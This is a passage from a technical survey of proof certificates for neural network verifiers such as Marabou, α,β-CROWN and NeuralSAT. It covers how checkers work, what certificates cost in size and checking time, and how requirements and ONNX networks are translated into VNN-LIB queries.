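The soundness theorem of Davis and Wu assumes that the bound calculation is sound, so it covers the method but not the GPU arithmetic. A certificate would need the slopes and multipliers used to derive every implication in the final proof. A SAT proof in a format such as LRAT could cover the logical steps, since they involve only phases.

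Clauses can also come from an earlier query. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse Marabou's clauses across related queries on the same network, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. They prove that a clause remains valid if the new query's allowed inputs and violating outputs are subsets of the old ones. A clause can become false if the new query allows more inputs. If x1 could go up to 1.2 in the last example, both ReLUs could be active at x1 = 1.2, x2 = 0.5, and the clause would be false. A certificate for the second query therefore has to include the first query's proof of each reused clause and show that the new query is narrower.

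Two other features of α,β-CROWN complicate certificates. For smaller networks, it can call a MILP solver, which returns no slopes, so the result would need a VIPR certificate instead. α,β-CROWN also supports curved functions such as tanh and sine. A checker can test an upper line for ReLU at two points, but for a curved function it has to show that the line stays on the correct side of the curve throughout the range, which requires rigorous bounds on the function's values.

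### NeuralSAT's proof trees

A verifier can leave most of these items out of the proof and let the checker do more computation. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer take this approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). They observe that the leading complete verifiers for ReLU networks all split on phases, so a proof can consist of only the phases at each leaf. They call their format activation pattern tree proof (APTP).

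Their example network has two inputs, four ReLUs and two outputs, and the proof has four leaves:

1. ReLU 4 is inactive.
2. ReLU 4 is active and ReLU 2 is inactive.
3. ReLUs 4, 2 and 1 are active.
4. ReLUs 4 and 2 are active and ReLU 1 is inactive.

The file also states the limits on the inputs and the condition on the outputs. It leaves out the weights, which the checker reads from the network file. The verifier only has to record the phases each time it settles a case, so existing tools need few changes to support the format. Duong and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

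The checker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. For each leaf, it then encodes the network, the query and the leaf's phases as a MILP and uses Gurobi to check whether any values satisfy it. If Gurobi finds every leaf infeasible, the checker accepts the proof. Because the checker starts from the original query each time, its result does not depend on the verifier's cuts, clauses or intermediate bounds being correct. The encoding needs a range for each ReLU's input, which the checker has to compute itself.

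*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* argues that the check is sound and complete because each leaf reduces to a linear program. A leaf does so only if it fixes the phase of every ReLU. The first leaf in the example leaves three ReLUs open and so covers eight combinations of phases. Unless tight ranges fix these three, Gurobi has to search the combinations, so the checker may repeat part of the verifier's work in different software.

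The checker also relies on Gurobi being correct, and Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic. The paper suggests using several solvers as a safeguard, but solvers can make the same error, as they did on the ω network. The abstract describes the checking algorithm as proven correct. The paper reports testing the program, about 800 lines of Python, with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's paths up to a limited depth. These tests give weaker assurance than the machine-checked proof of the Imandra checker.

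In the experiments, Duong and colleagues used eight convolutional and eight fully connected networks, with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters, and 25 properties for each network. Depending on the configuration, the verifiers proved between 337 and 400 of the 400 queries. The checker accepted 93.7% of the proofs from one of the two GPU verifiers and 99.4% from the other. The proofs from the two tools looked quite different:

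| | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves to check, mean | 95 | 230 |
| Leaves to check, median | 36 | 180 |
| Complexity of each MILP, mean | 601 | 414 |
| Complexity of each MILP, median | 545 | 179 |

α,β-CROWN produced more leaves, but each was simpler. Duong and colleagues suggest that a verifier could deliberately produce larger trees with simpler leaves, because a checker can process leaves in parallel. During development, an engineer could use the fastest settings and switch to proof-friendly ones for the final run.

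They also compared their checker with Marabou's on 54 queries. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with theirs. The slides list a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204 for Marabou's checker, which is impossible because a median of 204 implies a mean of at least 102. If those two labels are swapped, the median check took 4 seconds with Marabou's checker and 9 with theirs, or 3 if the labels for their checker are also swapped. Either way, the large gain comes from the difficult queries. In the PICID experiments, however, NeuralSAT's proofs on ACAS Xu were slow to check.

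### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks the bounds themselves. It defines neural networks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In its format for α,β-CROWN certificates, the verifier stores an interval and a pair of linear bounds for each step of the network's calculation, along with the slopes of the unstable ReLUs. The checker recomputes each step and compares the results with the certificate.

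The format also has a field named beta. According to LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta*, part of TorchLean's online documentation, each entry is −1, 0 or 1, for a ReLU that is inactive, unconstrained or active. These entries are not β-CROWN's multipliers. For y = ReLU(x), an entry of 1 lets the checker replace the ReLU with x, but without a multiplier, the bound over the whole input range stays at −1. The documentation also lists no fields for a split tree, cuts or clauses.

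The checker accepts stored bounds that match its own up to a small tolerance, because the file stores numbers in decimal form. A stored bound can therefore be slightly too tight. If later steps use it, the result is reliable only when the final margin exceeds the accumulated error. A checker that continued with its own recomputed bounds would avoid this problem.

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 queries about fully connected MNIST networks:

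| Method | Queries proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, checked in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN, checked in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjustable slopes, checked in Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a CPU | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a GPU | 13 | 7.67 s |

The results in the last two rows count as proved only after Lean has replayed the exported bounds. So the external verifier settled more than twice as many queries as TorchLean confirmed by its own methods.

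Even the checked rows are not fully proved in Lean. The program that produced them uses Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, and the kernel cannot verify calculations with them without further assumptions. A checked result means that a program written in Lean repeated the calculation, possibly with rounding errors. TorchLean also contains an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, for which George and colleagues proved interval calculations sound, but this model is much slower. In a separate experiment with a neural controller, one refinement step took about 1,212 seconds with the exact model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

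The central theorem has the desired form, "if the checker accepts, the bound holds". LeanDojo's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* explains that the theorem applies to any bounding method whose single-step rules are sound. The theorem will cover α,β-CROWN only once someone has proved that method's rules sound. George and colleagues have proved interval propagation sound and describe moving α,β-CROWN's full optimisation and branch and bound into Lean as ongoing work.

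### What α,β-CROWN exports

α,β-CROWN's developers mention no certificate for "holds" answers in their description for VNN-COMP 2026. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the phrase "certified bounds" refers to bounds that the method guarantees in theory, rather than to data that another program can check.

LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates*, part of TorchLean's documentation, describes a way to export data by setting the variable ABCROWN_CERT_OUT to a file path and running α,β-CROWN. The page suggests adding the export code to a script from a separate project on neural controllers, so this looks like a local modification rather than a standard feature of the verifier.

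The exported file lists the leaves of a search that splits the input range. For each leaf, it gives the range of the inputs, the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computed, and the thresholds that they have to exceed. TorchLean's checker for this file runs no bound propagation. LeanDojo's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate* lists two checks:

- Each leaf's input range lies inside the range of the whole query.
- At least one lower bound in each leaf exceeds its threshold.

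Neither check verifies that the bounds are true, so a file with invented bounds could pass both. The checks also do not verify that the leaves cover the whole input range, so a file with a single tiny leaf would pass both. The documentation recommends the checker for testing file export and helping reviewers, which are reasonable uses.

The available formats therefore differ in how much of the work the checker repeats:

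| Format | What it stores for a leaf or bound | What the checker does | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTP | Phases | Solves a MILP | Gurobi and the Python program |
| TorchLean, step by step | Intervals, linear bounds, slopes and phases | Recomputes each step | Lean's floating-point arithmetic and any unproved rules |
| TorchLean, leaf file | Input range, bounds and thresholds | Compares numbers | α,β-CROWN's bounds |

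APTP has a split tree but no slopes, and TorchLean's step-by-step format has slopes but no split tree. A certificate with slopes, multipliers and a tree would let an exact checker confirm each leaf without solving an optimisation problem.

NY, a verifier with its own β-CROWN branch and bound, comes closer to this. Its developer's documentation describes certificates that list premises and exact multipliers, such as 1/2. An external checker called Clean replays them. The documentation's example proves a bound over the whole input range, without splits. NY writes certificates by default when its Lean proof layer is on, but its competition mode turns them off to settle more queries. These are the developer's claims, without an independent evaluation.

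## The size of certificates and the cost of checking them

Certificates for "holds" answers vary widely in size, mainly because some formats leave more work to the checker. An APTP file is short because the checker has to solve an optimisation problem at every leaf, while Marabou's proofs are long because they contain a vector for every leaf and lemma.

### What makes a proof large

The size of a Marabou proof is roughly the number of vectors times the number of entries per vector times the bytes per entry. The splits add little to this, because recording a split only requires identifying one ReLU. A tree with 12,900 leaves has 12,899 splits.

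In 2022, Marabou's proofs for ACAS Xu had about 12,900 leaves per query on average. Each leaf has a vector with one entry per equation, or about 305 entries for these networks. At 8 bytes per entry in double precision, the vectors would take about 31 megabytes per query. This estimate leaves out lemmas and assumes that every vector is stored with its zeros and that preprocessing has not removed any neurons.

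Lemmas take up most of the space. In 2025, Isac and colleagues counted the vectors in Marabou's proofs for 82 ACAS Xu queries and found an average of 302,021 per proof, including both leaves and lemmas. Newer versions of Marabou also add an equation for each ReLU, so a vector has about 605 entries and takes up 4.8 kilobytes. Under the same assumptions, an average proof needs about 1.5 gigabytes, almost 50 times the first estimate.

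The paper does not give sizes in bytes, but this figure is plausible given the 16-gigabyte memory limit, which is enough for about 3.3 million full vectors, or 11 times the average proof. The average excludes the 57 queries on which Marabou ran out of memory, so it understates the size of the hardest proofs. Proofs for smaller networks can be small. Without lemmas, about nine in ten of the proofs in the Imandra experiments were under 5 megabytes.

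A verifier can store only the nonzero entries of a vector, along with their positions. If a position takes 4 bytes, each nonzero entry takes 12 bytes instead of 8, so this saves space when fewer than two thirds of the entries are nonzero. The toy vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) would shrink from 40 bytes to 36. The saving would be far larger for a leaf of a large network that depends on just a few neurons, and the checker could skip all the equations whose multiplier is 0.

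Certificate size also depends on how many digits each number needs. A double-precision number takes 8 bytes in binary but can take more than 20 characters as decimal text, and an exact fraction can be longer still. A Farkas vector with a large margin can still pass the check after rounding, so a verifier could store most vectors with 4 bytes per entry and keep the longer version only where the rounded one fails.

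### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Marabou stores lemmas as soon as it derives them, before it can determine whether the proof will need them. Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary ones in two steps each time the search refutes a leaf.

The first step finds the lemmas that a leaf depends on. The algorithm lists the bounds used to check the leaf's vector. If one of these bounds came from a lemma, the proof needs that lemma, and the algorithm examines the lemma's vector in the same way. Each lemma may depend only on earlier ones, so the process cannot loop. Once the search finishes a branch, Marabou deletes every lemma in it that the proof does not need.

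The second step uses the margin by which the maximum of a leaf's weighted sum falls below 0. This margin is often large, so the proof may still work with a weaker bound. For each lemma, the algorithm calculates how much the maximum would rise if the query's original bound replaced the lemma's bound. It then drops lemmas, starting with the smallest increase, until the next one would use up the margin. For a single vector, this removes as many dependencies as possible.

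For example, the proof of the toy query without splits uses its first lemma, f1 ≥ 1, to prove b2 ≤ −2, which gives the second lemma, f2 ≤ 0. The leaf uses only the second lemma.

The first step keeps both lemmas, because the leaf depends on the second and the second depends on the first. The second step removes the first lemma. The rule behind f2 ≤ 0 requires only b2 ≤ 0, which leaves a margin of 2, and the query's original bound f1 ≥ 0 gives exactly b2 ≤ 0. This reduces the proof from three vectors to two.

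A lemma can use up its whole margin in this way, but a leaf cannot, because a maximum of exactly 0 is not a contradiction. The algorithm printed in the paper applies the same test to both, so it would allow a leaf's maximum to reach 0. This error could make the checker reject a valid proof, but it could not make the checker accept a false one.

Treating each vector separately does not always give the smallest proof. In one example from the paper, a vector has a margin of 1 and depends on two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6. Either lemma can be dropped, but not both. Dropping the one that contributes 0.5 doesn't shrink the proof if another part needs it anyway, so the algorithm keeps lemmas already in use and drops the other one. A third version of the algorithm first drops the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas.

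Removing leaves from the tree can save much more, but none of these methods does so. If the toy query includes the bound b1 ≤ 0.5 that Isac and colleagues assumed in 2022, the vector (−1, 0, 0) gives a maximum of −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 at the root, so one vector replaces the three-leaf tree. This works only because the assumed bound conflicts with the network, so a surprisingly short proof can be a sign that the query contradicts itself.

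### What minimisation saved

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks and report that the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. The table compares Marabou with all lemmas kept and Marabou with both steps, using averages over the queries that every version solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors, all lemmas | Vectors, minimised | Solving, all lemmas | Solving, minimised | Checking, all lemmas | Checking, minimised |
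|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s | 295 s | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 s | 93 s | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s | 1,583 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 61 s | 60 s | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.55 s | 0.58 s | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
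| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 s | 14.9 s | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Since minimisation keeps every leaf, the ACAS Xu proofs had at most 52,890 leaves on average. At least 82% of the vectors in the original proofs were therefore unnecessary lemmas.

Part of the saving in checking time on ACAS Xu comes from the new data structures rather than from shorter proofs. Isac and colleagues also ran a version with these data structures that removed no lemmas. This version cut checking time from 66 to 47 seconds on ACAS Xu but raised it from 5.9 to 7.8 seconds on SafeNLP. Compared with this version, minimisation reduced checking time on ACAS Xu by 83% instead of 88%.

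The smallest proofs did not always lead to the most solved queries. On ACAS Xu, both steps together gave 104 "holds" answers, three fewer than the first step alone, and ran out of memory 11 times. The version that starts with the most dependent lemmas gave 96 and ran out of memory 20 times, possibly because the more thorough methods have to store more information about each lemma during the search.

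The choice also depends on how often someone will check the proof. On the CORA network, solving and checking together took 2,911 seconds per query with all lemmas, 1,719 with the first step alone and 1,849 with both steps. Using both steps makes the proof about 40% shorter than using the first step alone, which helps if several people need to store or recheck it.

### Proofs about a smaller network

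Another way to shorten a proof is to use a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the property holds for a smaller, abstract network. The second shows that the abstract network over-approximates the original, meaning that its possible outputs for each allowed input include the original network's output. Together, the two parts show that the property holds for the original network.

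The paper uses a method from the verifier CORA that removes neurons and replaces their combined effect with a range. The paper's example network has four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, and the property is that the output is never negative. For the allowed inputs, three of the hidden neurons have these ranges:

| Neuron | Range | Weight to the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
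| 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 to 0.11 | −5 | −0.55 to −0.45 |

The abstract network drops these three neurons and adds to the output a constant that can take any value from −0.55 to −0.45. Marabou can handle such a constant as a pair of inequalities or as an extra input with these limits.

To check the second part, a program needs the original query and the abstract network. It confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones and recomputes the range for the removed neurons. The program does not have to decide which neurons to remove, and it can use exact arithmetic because the check runs only once per query.

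An arithmetic error in the paper shows why this check matters. The two remaining neurons contribute between 0.3 and 1.1, so the output of the abstract network lies between −0.25 and 0.65. The paper gives −0.05 to 0.45, and uses these numbers as the limits on the constant when it describes the query for Marabou. With the three neurons removed, these limits would exclude every output that the original network can produce, so a proof about the abstract network would not establish anything about the original. A checker that recomputed the range would reject the abstraction.

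The correct range also shows a drawback of using a smaller network. It includes negative numbers, so the ranges alone don't prove the property, and the verifier has to use how the two remaining neurons depend on each other. If the abstract network has a counterexample that the original does not, the proposed algorithm restores some of the detail and tries again. It produces proofs only after a verifier has returned "holds" for the abstract network, so any fast verifier can do the earlier rounds, but the last abstract query has to be solved again with proof production turned on.

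Fewer neurons mean shorter vectors and fewer possible splits, so the proofs should be smaller. However, looser ranges can force the verifier to split more often. The paper has no experiments showing which effect is larger, and it lists an implementation and an evaluation as next steps.

### When checking takes longer than solving

With Marabou's own checker, checking usually took much less time than solving, except on the CORA benchmark, where checking took 1,633 seconds on average and solving took 1,278. With minimisation, the number of "holds" answers rose from 107 to 122. Isac and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to faster checking, so the five-hour limit apparently covered both solving and checking.

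The CORA proofs had a sixth as many vectors as the ACAS Xu proofs, but each vector took much longer to check. Dividing the averages gives about 0.22 milliseconds per vector for ACAS Xu and 33 milliseconds for CORA, 150 times as long. To check a vector, the program multiplies it by the matrix of equations, which contains all the network's weights. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and the CORA network has about 574,000, 44 times as many. The rest of the difference may come from denser vectors or slower memory access.

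Other formats trade size against checking time differently. In the four-leaf example in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, the proof tree has three splits, but the APTP file lists nine phases because it repeats the whole path for each leaf. A balanced tree with the 12,900 leaves of an average ACAS Xu query would be about 14 splits deep, so its APTP file might take 2 megabytes as text. This is far smaller than Marabou's vectors, but checking such proofs took an average of 47 minutes in the PICID experiments.

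Repeating the path lets a checker process each leaf independently, so it can divide the leaves among many processor cores. It can do the same with Marabou's proofs, because checking a leaf requires only the query, the splits above it and the lemmas that apply there. The checker can also check the lemmas in parallel. For each one, it assumes that all earlier lemmas are true and confirms that the new one follows. If every lemma passes, the first is true without any assumption, the second is true because the first is, and so on. In the ideal case, 16 cores would reduce the 1,633 seconds for CORA to about 102.

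### What the numbers suggest for larger networks

The published experiments with Marabou's proofs stop at 1,750 ReLUs, so figures for larger networks are extrapolations. The most predictable cost is the memory for the two vectors that Marabou keeps for each variable during the search. It grows with the square of the number of neurons, because a larger network has both more variables and longer vectors:

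| Network | ReLUs | Memory for the bounds' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9 MB |
| CORA | 1,750 | 340 MB |
| Hypothetical | 100,000 | 960 GB |

These figures are based on three variables and two equations per ReLU, full vectors and double precision. Sparse storage would reduce them, but it is hard to predict by how much.

Checking time is less predictable. If a fully connected network had 1.7 million weights, three times as many as the CORA network, and its proof had the same 49,202 vectors, checking would take about 80 minutes on one core, assuming the time per vector grows in proportion to the number of weights. The actual time would probably be longer, because the time per vector grew faster than the number of weights between ACAS Xu and CORA, and a larger network may also need more vectors. Minimisation would reduce the 80-minute estimate to about 15 minutes if it removed the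 same share of the proof as it did for CORA.

Certificates based on bound propagation should be smaller. In the earlier example with four layers of 100 unstable ReLUs, the slopes for a bound on the output take 1.6 kilobytes in single precision, while a full Farkas vector would take about 6.4 kilobytes. The slopes for the intermediate ranges add about 0.5 megabytes if the certificate proves these ranges once for the whole query. With 10,000 leaves, the total would be about 16 megabytes plus a few numbers for each split. The checker would still have to pass through all the network's weights for every leaf, so checking time would shrink less than certificate size.

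The number of leaves is the largest unknown, because it depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are. A verifier that switches off bounding methods it cannot justify has to write more leaves, and the checker has to check each one.

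## From the stated requirement and the network file to the verifier's query

A certificate proves only a statement about the query that the verifier started from. But an engineer wants to know whether the system meets a requirement, for example that a collision-avoidance system does not advise a strong turn when the intruder is distant. People and programs translate this requirement several times before the verifier starts its search, and a mistake in any translation can leave the certificate valid but the engineer's conclusion about the system false.

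If a query covers more inputs or more violations than the rule requires, "holds" still implies the rule, and the worst outcome is a false alarm. If it covers too few, the verifier can return "holds" even though the system breaks the rule on an input the query left out.

### From a sentence to inequalities

The first step is to turn "distant" into a number. *SpecRepair* (2021) includes a table of ACAS Xu properties, the first two of which require a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, about 17 kilometres. They also require the aircraft to fly at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder at 60 or less. An engineer who copied all three conditions would prove the rule only for very slow intruders.

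The second step is to express "do not advise a strong turn" as a condition on five scores. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) states that the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) reverse this in *Vehicle*, where they describe the system as carrying out the action with the highest score. A query based on that reading would check whether a strong turn can have the highest score, and "holds" would show only that the network never ranks a strong turn last.

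The engineer can also make mistakes when negating the rule. The network breaks the rule if strong left or strong right has the lowest score. If the engineer writes these two conditions as separate assertions, the verifier looks for an input that meets both. Only an exact tie does, so the verifier will nearly always return "holds". Strict inequalities cause the query to miss violations where the two strong turns tie for the lowest score. The system has to advise one of them, but neither score is strictly the lowest.

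Some conditions do not appear in the query. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that ACAS Xu has a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The rule about distant intruders depends on neither, so it has to hold for all 45 networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists a similar property, that the network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large. Vertical separation is not an input, so this condition determines which network files to check. All 45 networks have inputs and outputs of the same shape, so a verifier cannot detect that it received the wrong file.

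### Scaled inputs and the embedding gap

Networks learn best from inputs of similar magnitude, so developers scale measurements before training. Suppose a network expects the distance in feet divided by 60,000, and the engineer counts 54,000 feet or more as distant. The query must require an input of at least 0.9. If the engineer forgets the scaling and writes 54,000, the query covers only inputs that the network never receives, and the engineer can't conclude anything about real flights from a result of "holds".

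In *Vehicle*, a later paper on the same tool, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking the two sets of quantities. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind, whose speed changes by at most 1 per time step, pushes the car sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A neural network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. To stay on the road, the car must always be within 3 metres of the centre.

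The requirement on the network follows in three steps:

1. In each time step, the position changes by the velocity plus the wind. The next position is therefore 2p − q + c plus the change in wind, where p is the current position and q the previous one.
2. Replacing p and q with the readings s and r adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75.
3. If c + 2s − r lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre.

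The network must meet this condition whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres, the largest value the sensor can report while the car is on the road. Daggitt and colleagues split the full proof into three lemmas. The first shows that any controller that meets the condition keeps the car on the road. The second connects the condition in metres to a condition on the network's scaled inputs. The third, which a verifier can prove, states that the trained network meets the scaled condition.

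The scaled inputs are x0 = (s + 4)/8 and x1 = (r + 4)/8, so both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. In these variables, the condition on the output y becomes 2.75 < y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 < 5.25. Suppose an engineer scales the input ranges but leaves the condition in metres, as −1.25 < y + 2·x0 − x1 < 1.25. A network that always returns −0.5 satisfies this condition, because the sum then stays between −1.22 and 1.22, and a verifier could produce a valid certificate that it does. But if the car has just moved from the centre to 3 metres, this controller sends it to about 5.5 metres, far off the road.

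Some translations deliberately allow more inputs than the requirement does. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which the network receives as 0 or 1. Queries usually allow every number from 0 to 1, because listing separate values slows the verifier down. The verifier may then return a counterexample with a meaningless input value such as 0.005, but a result of "holds" is still correct because the range includes both 0 and 1.

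### How Vehicle compiles a specification

Vehicle is a language for writing requirements in the original units. The user declares the network by the type of its inputs and outputs, defines the scaling as an ordinary function, and states the property in metres. Vehicle's compiler then produces the queries. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe the main steps:

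1. The compiler negates a property that starts with "for all", which turns it into a search for a violation.
2. It replaces each use of the network with new variables for its inputs and outputs and records how they depend on the user's variables.
3. It solves these equations for the user's variables. In the car example, this gives s = 8·x0 − 4 and r = 8·x1 − 4.
4. It substitutes the solutions into the property and writes one or more queries, along with a tree that records how to combine the answers.

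The car property produces two queries because the sum can be too large or too small. The user does not have to negate or scale anything by hand.

Solving for every element of a large input separately would be slow, because ordinary Gaussian elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The compiler therefore first tries to solve for the whole input at once and considers single elements only if that fails. It compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about 0.47 seconds. For two other properties, compile time grew linearly with the number of inputs, up to 6,000.

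Vehicle cannot prove more than the verifier it calls. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car that follows another and has to brake if the gap p is greater than v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B the braking strength. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle would reject this property with an explanation.

The engineer would then have to replace the curve with straight lines, and the choice of lines determines which cases the query covers. For B = 0.5 and a closing speed between 0 and 2, the condition is p > v². The tangent at v = 1 gives p ≥ 2v − 1, which covers every required case. The line through the curve's end points gives p ≥ 2v, which leaves out cases such as v = 1, p = 1.5. A certificate based on the second line would be valid, but the network might fail to brake in the omitted cases.

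### The link to a theorem prover

For the first lemma, about the car and the wind, Daggitt and colleagues use the interactive theorem prover Agda. Vehicle generates an Agda file that contains the specification and introduces the network as a postulate, an assumption that Agda accepts without proof. The network's weights never enter Agda. In 2022, the car's controller had more than 20,000 neurons, whereas earlier proofs in the theorem prover Coq covered networks of 10 or 20 neurons.

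Agda confirms the network's property by calling Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's answer in a stored file. That file also contains a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint of its contents. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version. A matching hash shows that Marabou received this file, but not that it read the file correctly.

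Agda therefore takes several things on trust:

- Marabou's "holds" answers, because Vehicle does not yet check certificates.
- The code that reads the network file and the stored results.
- The translation of the specification into Agda, which Daggitt and colleagues have not proved correct.
- The assumption that the network computes with real numbers.
- The model of the car, including the limits on the wind and the sensor error.

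An Agda proof shows that the translation into verifier queries is sound for a formal model of the core language. The paper on the compilation algorithm gives an informal soundness argument and leaves a fully formal proof to future work. Such a proof would extend certificates from the verifier's queries to the original specification. Komendantskaya also lists as a next step building a verified checker into languages such as Vehicle.

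### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

Many verifiers read their queries in the VNN-LIB format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four shortcomings of the first version and describe how the second fixes them:

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | No formal definition, so tools accept incompatible variants | A formal grammar |
| Networks | One network with one input and one output | Several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and access to hidden values |
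| Number types | None | A declared type for every variable, such as float32 or real |
| Meaning | No formal definition | A formal definition, which Roy and colleagues wrote out in Agda to check its consistency |

The core of a query for the rule about distant intruders looks like this in the new version:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.9))
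(assert (or
  (and (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,1])
       (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,2]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,4]))
  (and (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,1])
       (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,2]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,3]))))
```

A complete file also has a version number line and limits on the other inputs. Positions start at 0, so Y[0,3] is the fourth score, strong left, and Y[0,4] is strong right. An engineer who counts from 1 would write Y[0,4] and Y[0,5], which a type checker rejects because the declared shape has no position 5. The type checker cannot detect the mistake if the engineer writes Y[0,1], the score for weak left, instead of Y[0,3].

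The type "real" allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the network rounds its results when it runs. With a type such as float32, the query refers to that type's arithmetic.

The query refers to the network by a declared name, which the user links to a file when starting the verifier. The verifier then matches inputs and outputs by their order. This lets engineers re-export a network without rewriting the query, but the type check can miss mistakes. Any of the 45 ACAS Xu files fits the declaration above, so a user can link the wrong one without an error. If a new export swaps the order of two inputs with the same shape, the query still passes the type check but constrains the wrong inputs.

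VNN-LIB 2.0 removes another source of error by allowing a query to refer to several networks. In version 1.0, users who wanted to compare two networks, or two runs of the same one, had to merge them into a single file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. A query in version 2.0 can declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure with different weights, so a verifier can reuse bounds from one network for the other.

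VNN-COMP adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that all benchmarks in the regular track included version 2.0 files, and that some in the extended track had no other version. The tools handled most of these files and fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support. The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027. Roy and colleagues have also received a proposal for a standard certificate format.

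### What a network file means

The network is usually in ONNX, a format that describes it as a graph of operators such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. Developers train the network in another system and convert it to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. If the converted network differs from the original and the developer deploys the original, a valid certificate applies only to the converted network.

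The same problem can result from a deliberate design choice. CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers, can also handle properties in original units. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it does so by generating an ONNX file that includes the scaling. Vehicle instead moves the scaling into the query and leaves the network file unchanged.

ONNX has no complete formal definition of what its operators compute. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution in a single sentence, without a formula, and referred to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of other operators. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is less critical and says ONNX has a mathematical semantics that meets one of the paper's objectives "more or less". Operators also change between releases, so each has a version number, and the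 network file records which set of versions it uses.

A working group formed in 2024 is developing a safety-related profile of ONNX, a subset of operators with precise definitions. Roy and colleagues write that the group had not announced a release date as of 2026.

VNN-LIB 2.0 is defined relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format has to supply, so its definition doesn't have to wait for a formal account of ONNX. The list includes the number types, a way to refer to values inside the network, and a function that assigns each network its mathematical meaning. The rest of the definition works for any format that supplies these items. The meaning of a query is therefore precise except for the meaning of the network, which still depends on a formal account of ONNX.

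### Parsing and preprocessing

A verifier's parser has to fill in whatever the documentation leaves open. Average pooling, for example, replaces the values in a sliding window with their average. With a window of 2, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 become 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 if the window moves one place at a time, and 1.5, 3.5 if it moves two. Zhou and colleagues traced false "holds" answers from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. A certificate that started from constraints with this mistake could have flawless arithmetic and still be about the wrong network.

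Parsing errors can also produce false counterexamples. In the CAISAR experiments, Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples for ACAS Xu properties 4, 5 and 9, although none should exist. Running the network on the reported inputs exposes such errors.

After parsing, the verifier simplifies the query. The proofs of Marabou and PICID start after this step, so a checker cannot detect a mistake in the simplification, such as a false bound that rules out every real violation.

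Preprocessing does not have to stay outside the proof. The verifier could start from the original constraints and justify each simplification:

- A tightened bound needs a Farkas vector or a lemma, the same data Marabou already records during the search.
- Fixing a ReLU's phase follows from a bound on its input.
- Merging two equal variables follows from the equation between them.

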